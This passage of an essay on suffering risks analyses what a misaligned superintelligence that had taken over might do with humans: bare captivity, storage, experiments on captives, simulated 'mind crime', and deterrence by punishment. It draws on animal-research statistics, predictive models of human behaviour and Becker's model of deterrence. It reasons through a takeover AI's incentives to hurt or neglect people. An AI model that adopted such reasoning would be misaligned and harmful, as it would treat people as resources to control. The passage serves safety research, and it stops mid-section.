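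Bare shelter might be less miserable than it sounds. Sotala and Gloor cite research in which people living in slums were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, often because of family, work or prayer. But satisfaction is only part of well-being, and other research they cite found that everyday feelings depend more on things like autonomy, respect and having someone to count on in an emergency. Captivity would remove most of people's autonomy, but letting families live together would take no more resources than separating them, so an AI would need a particular reason to keep them apart.

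### Captives who produce nothing

According to the same essay, the comparison with farming fails because farm animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something from them, and a mature superintelligence would have nothing to get from humans.

This is a good objection when applied to the worst farming practices. Breeders produce chickens that grow painfully fast because people buy meat by weight. Farmers crowd hens together to get as many eggs as possible from each barn. Neither reason would apply to a captive who only had to exist. There are also so many farm animals only because people want to eat them. An AI would have no reason to multiply captives who produced nothing, so neglect alone would probably fall far short of an s-risk.

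But a product also gives the keeper a reason to look after whoever makes it. Dead hens don't lay, which is one reason why farmers vaccinate them. If an AI wanted only the human species to survive, it could let many individuals get ill or die without failing at anything it cared about. (An AI that planned to trade people later would have more reason to keep them well.)

A wildlife reserve may therefore be a closer comparison than a farm. Rangers who protect a species don't usually feed every hungry animal or treat every sick one, and some would say that doing so spoils what they are protecting. An AI that valued humans as an interesting species might likewise fence off some land and leave people there without modern medicine. Their lives might then be about as hard as most human lives were before 1800, when roughly half of all children died before growing up. That would be a terrible loss,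 even though the AI intended no harm.

### Storage, sedation and alteration

Keeping people awake may not be the way to preserve them that uses the fewest resources. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that it might take less to digitise everyone, then run the copies or rebuild the bodies when it was more convenient. An AI that wanted to use even less could keep only genetic data and an archive of the internet, and recreate humanity from those. That would kill everyone now alive, but the stored data couldn't suffer.

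Keeping people frozen would also take little upkeep. According to another comment, the insulated tanks used in cryonics, the practice of freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, lose only about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day. Someone has to top them up every few days or weeks. Nobody can yet revive a frozen mouse, let alone a person, so before an AI could make a frozen person suffer, it would have to learn how to revive them or reconstruct the mind from the frozen brain.

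Sedation saves much less. An unconscious person still needs food, warmth and oxygen, plus constant care to prevent infections, pressure sores and muscle wasting. Someone who is awake can do most of this themselves. An AI might sedate people while it moved or scanned them, but sedation makes little sense as a way to keep billions of people for centuries.

Altering people's brains to make them content would reduce the need to guard them, but people locked in a secure shelter might need very little guarding anyway. Their unhappiness then wouldn't hinder the AI, so it would have no reason to relieve it. Farmers make a similar calculation when they cut off piglets' tails without anaesthetic, a practice that Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* describes as common. Removing the tail stops other pigs from biting it and causing wounds that would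 lose the farmer money, while anaesthetic would only spare the piglet pain.

Alternatives that take few resources, such as storing people, would probably prevent a lot of suffering, but only if the AI counted a stored person as preserved. Neglect would last only if the AI insisted on keeping people awake and unaltered but didn't care how they felt, which is a fairly odd combination. The usual objection to storing or altering people is that they wouldn't want it, and an AI that took their wishes seriously would presumably want them to be comfortable too. The wildlife reserve is one exception. Another is a crude rule left over from training, such as never letting a human body die, which an AI might follow literally without caring about the reasons for it.

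Neglect seems more likely early in a takeover. The AI might not yet have a way to store people, and it might have wrecked the supply chains that fed them. It would also have far fewer resources than it expected to have later, and more urgent uses for them.

### A missing reason to care

Suffering caused by neglect would be a side effect in the strict sense, because the AI would lose nothing if people in a bare shelter stopped feeling anything. The AI would keep the shelter bare to save energy and materials, a reason that applies to everything it does. It would have no reason either to make people suffer or to end their suffering.

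The concern needed to prevent suffering depends on whether the suffering serves a purpose. An AI's concern for people would have to outweigh any such purpose, but if the suffering came from neglect, that concern would only have to outweigh the resources that comfort requires. Getting hens out of cages cost about two cents an egg, and mild concern among shoppers and voters was enough to achieve this for nearly half of American eggs, though not the rest. Comfort for preserved humans would take a far smaller share of an AI's resources. But people might no longer have any influence over the AI, so the concern would probably have to be its own.

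## Experiments on living people

An AI that didn't need people's labor or care about them might still want to study them. As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species that has built an AI, and an AI that killed them all might never be able to recreate them. Greenblatt estimates that keeping them alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's resources, so the research wouldn't have to be very valuable to justify it.

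The value of experiments on people would give a superintelligence a stronger reason to keep them than to hurt them. Much of that value would lie in questions the AI hadn't thought of yet, and it could store brains or digital copies to study later. American laboratories already hold many animals in reserve. The *Annual Report Summary* (2026) from APHIS, the government agency that inspects the laboratories, lists 45,510 monkeys and other primates that were held but not used in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with about 61,000 that were used. A human research subject might likewise spend most of the time waiting, and suffer more from the conditions of captivity than from any experiment.

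### What an AI could want to know

The most obvious reason to experiment on living people would be to study the human body. An AI planning a takeover might want to know what would incapacitate people, and one that meant to keep them alive would need to know what made them ill. Only the second purpose would remain after the takeover, and medicine has already answered many of the questions it raises. Blood samples, scans and tissue grown from a person's cells would answer many of the others without hurting anyone much. Some questions, such as how a poison builds up over several years, need a whole body, and the research would damage the subject's health. But this damage doesn't have to involve suffering, because most measurements of a heart or liver can be taken under anaesthetic.

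An AI might also want to know how its training gave it goals that its makers hadn't intended, for example if it planned to build successors that shared its goals. Its best evidence would be the training records and its own internal workings. It could also ask the people who trained it what they had been trying to do. Hurting them would only make their answers less reliable, given O'Mara's argument that fear and lack of sleep impair memory. The AI would need a few thousand people at most, so this is hardly a reason to preserve humanity.

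Distress looks more necessary if the AI wants to know how evolved minds behave under pressure, perhaps because it expects to meet other evolved species one day. It might study whether people keep cooperating when food runs short, or when they give in to a stronger opponent, and it couldn't observe despair in people who were comfortable. However, an AI with captives would already have watched billions of people live through its takeover, and it would have the records of every war, famine and prison that historians have studied. A new experiment would have to add something to that evidence.

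### The precedent of laboratory animals

Scientists have spent decades working out how much harm research on captives requires. *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (Russell and Burch, 1959) proposed three ways to reduce this harm: replacement, reduction and refinement. *The 3Rs and Humane Experimental Technique* (Hubrecht and Carter, 2019) reports that people throughout the world now use them as an ethical framework.

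Tannenbaum and Bennett (2015), in *Russell and Burch's 3Rs Then and Now*, went back to the original definitions of the 3Rs because later writers have often changed them. Replacement means using material that can't feel anything instead of conscious animals. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same amount of information with the same precision. Refinement means making painful or distressing procedures rarer or milder for the animals that scientists still use. All three are meant to reduce distress, but Russell and Burch did not want them to interfere with good science. An AI with no concern for its subjects could therefore adopt much of the programme, namely whatever improved its results or saved resources.

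Russell and Burch thought that kindness and good science usually went together. In their words, "the wages of inhumanity are paid in ambiguous or otherwise unsatisfactory experimental results". For example, in *Optimising reliability of mouse performance in behavioural testing*, Gouveia and Hurst (2017) gave mice the easy task of telling apart two urine samples. Mice picked up by the tail, which frightens them, were reluctant to explore and did badly, while mice moved in a small tunnel explored readily and gave clear results. Someone who had tested only the first group might have concluded that mice have a poor sense of smell.

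Distress can also make results more variable. The number of subjects needed for a given precision rises with the square of the standard deviation, so if stress doubled the standard deviation, a researcher would need four times as many subjects. That might not deter an AI with billions of captives. But more subjects wouldn't correct the error in the smell test, because fear skewed every frightened mouse's results in the same direction.

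*Handling method affects measures of anxiety, but not chronic stress in mice* (2022) reports that rough handling doesn't distort every measurement, and notes that laboratories still routinely pick mice up by the tail. Scientists can evidently keep using a harmful method for years even when a better one requires only a plastic tube. A superintelligence should be less likely to keep using a worse method out of habit.

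The nearest human precedent is Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments on prisoners at Dachau. The surgeon Robert Berger reviewed the records in 1990 and concluded that the work was scientifically worthless, partly because the doctors had no proper protocol and had falsified data. Cruel experiments therefore don't always produce knowledge, but a superintelligence would be a far more competent scientist than these doctors were.

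### How much pain research involves

British scientists have to report how much each animal suffered. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) counts 1.32 million experimental procedures and another 1.22 million procedures to breed genetically altered animals.

| Severity | What the animal experienced | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
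| Sub-threshold | Less than a skilled injection would cause | 17.2% |
| Mild | Slight or brief pain or distress at worst | 49% |
| Moderate | A clear disturbance that did not threaten life, including most surgery with anaesthetic and good pain relief | 28.9% |
| Severe | A major departure from normal health and well-being | 1.3% |
| Non-recovery | Anaesthetic throughout, and the animal never woke up | 4% |

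The ratings leave out harm from housing and transport. APHIS reports that US laboratories used about 630,000 animals in the 2025 fiscal year. About 63% felt no pain, and another 29% had their pain minimised. The remaining 48,436, or nearly 8%, felt pain that was not minimised, and three-quarters of those were hamsters and guinea pigs. The campaign group Rise for Animals points out that laboratories don't have to report the rats, mice and birds bred for research, so the figures probably cover only a small fraction of the animals used.

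Researchers in both countries work under rules meant to limit suffering, so the figures show how seldom research causes severe pain when people are trying to avoid it. They are weak evidence of what a researcher who didn't care about suffering would do.

In Britain, the share of animal procedures classed as severe fell from 3.4% in 2024 to less than half that in 2025. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to annual statistics on scientific procedures on living animals 2025*, Chris Magee of Understanding Animal Research, which defends such work, attributes much of the fall to new ways of checking batches of potentially lethal products. The number of mice used for these checks fell from 52,213 to 412. Severe outcomes in all safety tests required by regulators fell from more than 35,000 to about 3,500. Those tests must have accounted for roughly 70% of severe procedures in 2024. An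 AI that had taken over the world would have no products to license, so the most common reason for severe pain in British laboratories in 2024 wouldn't apply to it.

### Replacing the subjects

In April 2025 the FDA, the US drug regulator, announced a plan to replace many animal tests with computer models, cell lines and organoids (tiny lab-grown versions of organs). The plan began with monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from proteins that bind to a particular target. The agency expected the new methods to be cheaper and to predict human reactions better.

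The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) estimates that developing one such antibody typically takes 144 primates. At up to 50,000 dollars each, they cost up to about 7 million dollars, or 1% of the total cost of development. Accuracy is probably a stronger reason than cost for not relying on animal tests. More than 90% of drugs that look safe in animals are never approved, mostly because of problems that appear only in human trials.

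But that reason wouldn't apply to an AI that already had human subjects. In 2006 a company gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412. Monkeys had tolerated up to 500 times the volunteers' dose, but all six people had a life-threatening immune reaction within minutes. A researcher who cared only about getting an accurate answer would have started with humans.

Scientists responded by developing tests that use human blood and immune cells, which can now predict reactions of this kind. So an AI could study human biology without a whole human. Such methods don't yet cover everything. The FDA says there are validated alternatives to animal tests for skin allergies, but not for long-term poisoning or harm to a developing foetus. On the Science Media Centre's page, Sarah Bailey of the University of Bath says scientists also still need whole animals to study the brain, ageing and the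 immune system.

Russell and Burch doubted that biologists would ever replace all experiments on living animals. A superintelligence could presumably replace many more experiments than human scientists have, but it would have to check its models against real bodies before it could rely on them. The harmful experiments might therefore come early, before the models were reliable enough to replace them.

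### When distress is the object of the study

According to Tannenbaum and Bennett, Russell and Burch called distress "contingent" if the experiment would succeed without it, as when a cage is badly designed. They called it "direct" if the procedure would cause it even when done perfectly, as when a painkiller is tested on an animal in pain. They also counted distress as direct if the procedure caused pain that nobody yet knew how to relieve.

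That last group shrinks as medicine improves. Surgery was unavoidably painful before anaesthetics, and some experiments still are because current anaesthetics would interfere with what the scientist wants to measure. An AI that could switch off pain without changing anything else in the body could make nearly all physiology experiments painless. It would often have a reason to, because pain makes subjects move and release stress hormones, which can affect the results. But if pain didn't affect the results, the AI would have no more reason to relieve it than a farmer has to anaesthetise piglets.

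Sometimes distress is what the scientist wants to observe. In the forced swim test, a researcher puts an animal in deep water it can't escape and typically records how soon it stops struggling. Some researchers use this as a model of depression, a use the British government wants to stop licensing. The Home Office counted only 93 forced swim procedures in 2025, all on mice, and 53 of those used a water maze that tests memory. The statistics don't list other studies of fear and pain separately, so the total number of experiments about distress must be higher.

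Even fear can sometimes be studied humanely. Russell and Burch argued that fear need not be distressing if the animal can do something effective about it. Humans seek out this kind of fear when they climb mountains or play competitive sport. An AI could learn a lot about how people make decisions under pressure by giving them difficult games that they had a fair chance of winning.

An AI couldn't learn in this way how people behave when nothing they do helps, because the subjects would have to believe their situation was hopeless. It could reverse the harm afterwards or erase the memory, but the distress would be real while it lasted. The AI would have an instrumental reason, in the strict sense, to make them suffer, because the experiment would fail if they felt fine. It would have less reason if it only wanted to predict what people would do, since an unfeeling model of their behaviour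 might be enough.

### What the thousandth repetition adds

Suppose an AI wants to know how much a sudden alarm raises people's pulse on average. People differ, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is 10 beats per minute. With *n* subjects, the typical error in the estimated average is the standard deviation σ divided by the square root of *n*:

error = σ / √*n*

| Subjects | Typical error (beats per minute) | Improvement from the last subject |
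|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.00016 |

The thousandth person improves the estimate about a thirtieth as much as the hundredth. Together, the 900 people after the first hundred improve it by 0.68 beats per minute, which is less than most people's pulse varies from one minute to the next.

Greater precision is useful only if it might change what the AI does. If the AI would act differently only when the alarm raised the average pulse by more than 20 beats, and the first hundred people showed a rise of 12, the result would already be below the threshold by eight times the typical error, so testing more people would be pointless. The FDA reasons similarly about monoclonal antibodies. It now says that six-month studies are unnecessary if companies add an assessment of the other evidence to a three-month study, a change that should save hundreds of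 primates a year.

The best reason for a very large experiment is to detect rare effects. An AI would need about 3,000 subjects to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a reaction that affects one person in a thousand, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. It would need about three million for a reaction that affects one in a million, and nearly all of them would go through the procedure without showing anything new.

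An AI could also keep finding new questions to test, since just twenty procedures can be combined in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. But as it came to understand people better, it could predict more of the results and would learn less by checking them, just as an engineer who understands a bridge doesn't have to drive every combination of vehicles over it.

Digital copies complicate the argument. A copy restarted from the same state with the same inputs would respond in exactly the same way unless the AI added randomness, so the AI would learn nothing by simply repeating an experiment. But copies would also let it vary an experiment slightly using far fewer resources, so it would run more trials. In the pulse example, the benefit of one more subject is roughly σ/(2*n*^1.5). If the AI stopped when that benefit no longer justified the resources used, and each trial took a thousandth of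 the resources, it would run a hundred times as many trials. Diminishing returns would still stop it eventually, but only after many more copies had gone through the experiment.

### AIs with resources to spare

How far an AI would go also depends on what else it could do with its resources. Gloor (2016) argues in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that an AI that cared only about protecting a single paperclip would have far more to spare for side projects than one that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible. The same would be true of an AI that cared only about its own reward signal, the score that measures how well a system is doing in training. Gloor credits the idea to the researcher Carl Shulman.

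Gloor thinks someone could build an AI that cared only about its reward. A system that learns purely from rewards might find a way to set its own reward to the maximum. If it could plan ahead, it might first take over the world so that nobody could change the setting, then expand into other galaxies for protection and research. Today's leading models fit this description only partly, because they learn from huge amounts of text before learning from rewards.

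An AI like this would have enough resources to run experiments of very little value, and to run them painlessly. Suppose a painful experiment and a painless one give the same answer, but the painful one uses slightly less energy. The saving would hardly matter to an AI with energy to spare. It would choose the painless version if gentler treatment produced even slightly better data, or if it cared even slightly about its subjects.

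This reply fails when only the painful experiment can answer the question. An AI with plenty of resources could do all the painless studies and then study despair for whatever it could still learn. Whether an AI's goals are easily satisfied therefore matters mainly for experiments that study distress itself.

Even so, an AI protecting one paperclip could instead add another layer of shielding or recheck the existing layers, much as Bostrom's AI keeps recounting its paperclips. Nobody knows whether the thousandth study of human despair would make the paperclip safer than the thousandth layer of shielding would, since both would add almost nothing. But the study would require keeping people awake and desperate, and they might try to interfere. An AI obsessed with safety could easily decide that this risk outweighed the benefit.

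Gloor also suggests that AIs with easily satisfied goals may be easier to compromise with. If one AI wanted only to protect a single paperclip, an AI that wanted endless paperclips could promise to protect that paperclip in exchange for the first AI's spare matter and energy. Research of slight value would then have to compete with paperclip production for those resources again.

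## Simulated people used to predict behaviour

An AI could predict how people would behave by running models of them on a computer instead of testing living captives. Sotala and Gloor describe how an AI might simulate humans in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, put them in different situations to study psychology and sociology, and then destroy them. Bostrom, who raised this worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls it "mind crime" because the harm would happen inside the AI's own thinking. The AI would have no reason to keep a simulation running once it had nothing more to learn from it, so the simulated people might have very short lives, some of which could be awful.

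An AI could commit mind crime, the mistreatment of simulated people, without first taking over the world. A reader of *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes on part of the book *Superintelligence*, pointed out that mind crime doesn't stop actual humans from getting on with their lives. The simulated person might not be a copy of anyone real, either. According to *Mindcrime*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the moral problem arises if the model is a person, whether or not it is the same person as the one it represents. A simulation could therefore be terrible for whoever was inside it and still give an AI no reason to preserve humans.

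### Opponents, societies and aliens

An AI in the middle of a takeover would have a strong reason to predict its opponents' behaviour, such as whether a certain general would launch missiles. A digital copy of the general would be ideal, but the AI would have to capture him to scan his brain, and he would then no longer command any missiles. To predict people who were still free, it would have to rely on their messages, speeches and past decisions. Copies of captives might help a little. For example, a copy of the general's wife might know better than any record how he behaves under pressure.

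An AI might also want to know how a whole society would react to a rumour or a food shortage. It would need many minds that differed as real people do, but not any particular person's. The main advantage of copying real people is that an AI could run a scanned brain without understanding how it works. An AI that understood human minds well could invent as many people as it liked, and would have no further use for the originals.

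The third purpose Sotala and Gloor mention is replaying the evolution of life on Earth. Humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations, so at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space is probably very unlikely. Robin Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter. If an AI replayed evolution many times and intelligence nearly always appeared, the filter would have to be at another step, and the AI could better estimate how many rivals to expect.

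The guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk lists detailed simulations of evolution among the possible causes of s-risks. The AI wouldn't need preserved humans to run these simulations, and most of the suffering in them would be experienced by animals. They would also take enormous resources. Bostrom has estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. An AI that only wanted to know how species behave once they can build AI could skip most of this by starting with copies of modern people. But humans are a poor guide to how all other species would behave, and the AI would already have seen humans build an AI.

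(Grace's notes also list blackmail as a reason to simulate people, but its purpose would be to influence someone, not to learn anything.)

### Whether accurate prediction needs a mind

Any of these purposes would lead to suffering only if the AI's models could feel. People constantly predict one another without running copies of each other. A woman who knows her husband well can predict, without feeling any pain herself, that he will swear if he hits his thumb with a hammer.

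Arbital's article accepts that an AI advanced enough to model people in detail would usually have more efficient methods than brute-force simulation. It might work with probabilities, such as how likely a certain kind of person is to panic, without ever representing one exact individual. But such a model might still do enough of what a brain does to be conscious. The article also argues that with unlimited computing power, the best predictions would almost certainly come from simulating many possible versions of a person. Nobody knows how close a superintelligence would come to that limit.

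Researchers can at least measure how well behaviour can be predicted without copying a brain. The best-known early test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for roughly two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The original version of the study reported that the model predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them two weeks later.

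The revised version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also tries giving it the person's answers to other survey questions.

| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
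| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers. Much of each interview was unnecessary, since the interview method still got 67.1% right when Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript at random.

The model did much worse at predicting people's choices in five games played for real money, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. More information about a person didn't improve its predictions, which were no more accurate than predicting the average choice for everybody. It overestimated how much people would favour their own earnings.

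Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built models of individual people, known as digital twins, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies on subjects from luxury shopping to hiring algorithms. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748 for accuracy. A model given only basic facts such as age, income and politics scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

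The two studies used different models and measures, but the questions probably explain some of the difference in their results. Park and colleagues asked about religion, family and politics, which people also discuss when telling their life story. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues often asked people about situations that their earlier answers hardly touched on. The same problem would arise if a model of a general were used to predict the general's response to a hostile superintelligence, which the general has never faced.

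### Groups and unfamiliar situations

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.85, as good as human forecasters or better. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 119,330 participants. GPT-4 couldn't have recalled all the results from its training data, because many of the studies came out after its training ended.

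Models like this usually get the direction of an effect right but overestimate its size. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within each group. Simulated people's answers tend to be too similar, and if they vary half as much as real people's, the same difference looks twice as large. In Park and colleagues' experiments, even the best-informed simulations produced effects about five times too large.

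Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron to fix this. Few researchers publish individual participants' data, so the team invented respondents whose answers matched the published averages and spreads. On 15 studies that Chiron hadn't trained on, it predicted the direction of effects correctly 90.5% of the time. Its estimates of effect size were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.9 for leading general models. Predicting individuals remained hard. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, Ye and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 0.504 for Chiron and about 0.4 for the general models.

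Some of these predictions take little computing power. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that can run on a laptop and needs no interviews. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, although only on families of surveys it had seen in training. On new questions, it was less accurate than larger models.

Another example is Centaur, a 2025 model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its makers trained it on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments and claimed it could predict behaviour in any experiment described in words. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this claim has attracted pointed criticism. Some critics suspected that Centaur's predictions relied only on patterns in people's earlier choices, such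 as a habit of pressing the same button.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. One with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the behaviour of new participants in familiar experiments as well as their reproduction of Centaur did. The models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned when the researchers hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, so the models weren't relying only on participants' earlier choices. But on 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model without this training.

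Predicting behaviour doesn't generally require a copy of a brain, although today's models are much less accurate about individuals and unfamiliar situations. A superintelligence would presumably do better. It is less certain that such models feel nothing. Few researchers think a language model feels fear when it predicts that someone will be frightened, but a model's accuracy alone can't show whether it feels anything.

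### What a copy would add

In the dataset that Oh and Gobet used, a typical session is about 4,200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A model with 0.6 billion parameters does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, so it needs about five trillion calculations to process the session. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain at the level of individual neurons firing would take about 10¹⁸ calculations per second. If the session lasted half an hour, running a digital copy of a person for that long would take about 2 × 10²¹ calculations, several hundred million times as many as the model needs.

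The comparison makes the small model look better than it is, because the model can predict only choices in simple experiments, while a copy could respond to anything. But a superintelligence could choose from many designs between the two. It would have a reason to run a full copy only if the extra accuracy was worth the extra computing power.

For survey questions, the extra accuracy would probably be small. People gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time. A copy would have similar trouble predicting its original two weeks ahead, largely because the original would have slept, argued with people and read the news in the meantime. So on these questions, a copy might improve on Claude Opus 5.5 by about seven percentage points.

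The games for money are better evidence that copying people would help predict their behaviour. People's choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.90, but the choices of models that had read their interviews or survey answers correlated with theirs at only 0.45 to 0.50. An AI in a conflict would care a lot about what people do when something is at stake, and a copy of the right person might let it predict this much better than today's models can. It is unknown whether a copy would be much better than a superintelligence's own models.

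### Whether a copy would suffer

Functionalists think a state is pain because of what it does, such as drawing attention to an injury and making the person want it to stop. If so, a digital copy with the same internal organisation as a brain would feel pain too. Bostrom holds a view of this kind, and Closer to Truth's *Bostrom's Computational Functionalism* attributes it partly to his interest in computational neuroscience. David Chalmers supported a similar conclusion in 1995 with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with chips, one at a time. If each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, the person will keep insisting they feel the same. Chalmers found it hard to believe that their experience could fade without their noticing.

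John Searle thought that a simulation of a mind needn't be a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. On his view, consciousness depends on what brains physically do, and running the right program isn't enough. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really does add, so the dispute is partly about whether simulated pain, like simulated addition, is real.

Christof Koch defends a third position, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another. Under this theory, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran, but a machine with brain-like wiring might have a great deal. Researchers haven't agreed on a test that would decide between these views.

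Functionalism doesn't imply that every accurate model suffers. A model could predict that a man will swear when he hits his thumb without containing anything that works like his pain. The risk of suffering is greatest for full copies in frightening situations. To show how someone behaves when terrified, a copy would have to go through a state with all the effects of terror, which according to functionalists would be terror. The AI couldn't remove that state without spoiling the prediction. If the AI wanted to know how the same person would vote or what they would buy, it could keep the copy comfortable.

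In the discussion beneath Arbital's article, Christiano argued that even a basic grasp of what people object to would let an AI avoid the worst kinds of mind crime. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might have to model people in detail just to work out which of its models were people. Their disagreement matters mostly for AIs that are trying to avoid mind crime, since an indifferent AI would have no reason to check whether its models could suffer.

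### How experience multiplies

Digital copies could suffer far more in total than living captives could. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, while computer chips perform billions of steps, so with enough hardware a copy might think much faster than the original. An AI could also make more copies, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, points out that software can reproduce exactly and quickly whenever hardware is available. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime.

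The total amount of experience is the number of copies, *N*, times their speed relative to a living brain, *s*, times how long they run, *t*:

total experience = *N* × *s* × *t*

| Copies | Speed | Time on the clock | Experience of each copy | Total experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 1,000 times normal | 1 hour | 42 days | 42 days |
| 10,000 | 1,000 times normal | 1 hour | 42 days | 1,140 years |
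| 10,000 | 1,000 times normal | 1 year | 1,000 years | 10 million years |

The faster each copy runs, the fewer copies the same hardware can support. A computer that can run 1,000 copies at normal speed could instead run about 100 copies at ten times normal speed, or one copy at 1,000 times normal speed. Each arrangement produces 1,000 years of experience per year, so the total depends on how much computing power the AI devotes to copies and how much each second of experience requires. Running fewer copies faster mainly gives the AI its answers sooner and makes each copy endure more.

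Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Running at normal speed, these minds would together have about 3 × 10¹⁷ years of experience every second, as much as the eight billion people now alive would have in about 40 million years. Copying a few scanned captives on that scale could lead to an s-risk, but only if the AI had a use for so many copies and put a large share of them in distressing situations.

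Philosophers disagree about whether two identical runs of the same mind contain twice as much experience as one. Bostrom has argued that they do. An AI trying to learn something would rarely face the question, since it would have no reason to run an exact repeat. Arbital's article points out that an AI might model many possible versions of each person.

### When prediction stops being useful

During a takeover, a good prediction of what people would do might decide whether the AI won. But it would have limited hardware, it might not yet be able to scan a brain, and its most important opponents would still be free. Once it had won, it could copy everyone it had captured, but there would be hardly anyone left to outwit, and it could keep people in a secure shelter without knowing what each of them would do next.

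An AI could also use its computing power to design better factories or spacecraft, which would probably do more for most goals than another study of human voting habits. Even an AI with computing power to spare would need a question that simulated people could help it answer.

Other civilisations are the most likely source of such questions. Arbital's article suggests that an AI might model them because undetected aliens could be nearby, or because it suspects it is inside someone else's simulation. These questions would remain after humans had lost. But the AI would learn more from modelling many kinds of hypothetical alien than from running another copy of a human, so preserved people would have only a small part in the research.

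An AI that did use copies could also train a model that needs less computing power on their behaviour, much as Centaur's makers trained it on living people's choices. The benefit of extra data would gradually shrink. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the data for their largest model, the fourth doubling improved its predictions only half as much as the first. The AI would still need new data for unfamiliar situations, but for familiar ones it could delete the copies and use the model instead. As with experiments on living people, most of any suffering would probably come early.

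## Punishment and deterrence

An AI that could predict which people would resist it might still want to stop them from trying. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, distinguishes three ways prison can reduce crime. A prisoner can't burgle houses while locked up. A former prisoner may behave better to avoid going back. And people who have never been to prison may obey the law for fear of being sent there. Economists call this last effect deterrence.

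An AI could stop resisters from acting by holding them in a comfortable, secure shelter. Making them suffer may not discourage them from resisting again. Nagin and two colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that prison, compared with milder penalties such as probation, either leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly increases it. Any case for making resisters suffer therefore depends mostly on whether it deters other people.

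### Probability times severity

Economists usually analyse deterrence with a model from 1968, which Gary Becker reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Becker assumed that people commit a crime when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time. If *Y* is what the offender gains, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the penalty, all in the same units, then

expected gain = *Y* − *p* × *f*

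Suppose someone values wrecking one of the AI's power stations at 100 units. If the AI catches half of all saboteurs, any penalty above 200 should deter them. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 10,000.

In this simple version, only the product of *p* and *f* matters. Police and courts are expensive, while a harsher penalty may cost little more than a mild one, so a government could save money by catching very few people and punishing them extremely harshly. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so severely when they caught so few offenders.

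Becker counts the offender's suffering as a harm to society, which gives a government some reason for restraint. A misaligned AI would leave that harm out. The model therefore predicts rare and terrible punishments from an AI that found saboteurs hard to catch. But in the same model, an AI that caught 99% of them could deter the same person with a penalty of 102, barely more than the sabotage was worth to them. A superintelligence should be very good at catching saboteurs, so it should have little need for harsh penalties to make up for poor detection.

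Some people would be hard to deter however severe the punishment. A person who thought that wrecking the power station might save humanity would value doing so at far more than 100. The AI might threaten their children instead, but that would be hostage-taking.

### Certainty and severity in practice

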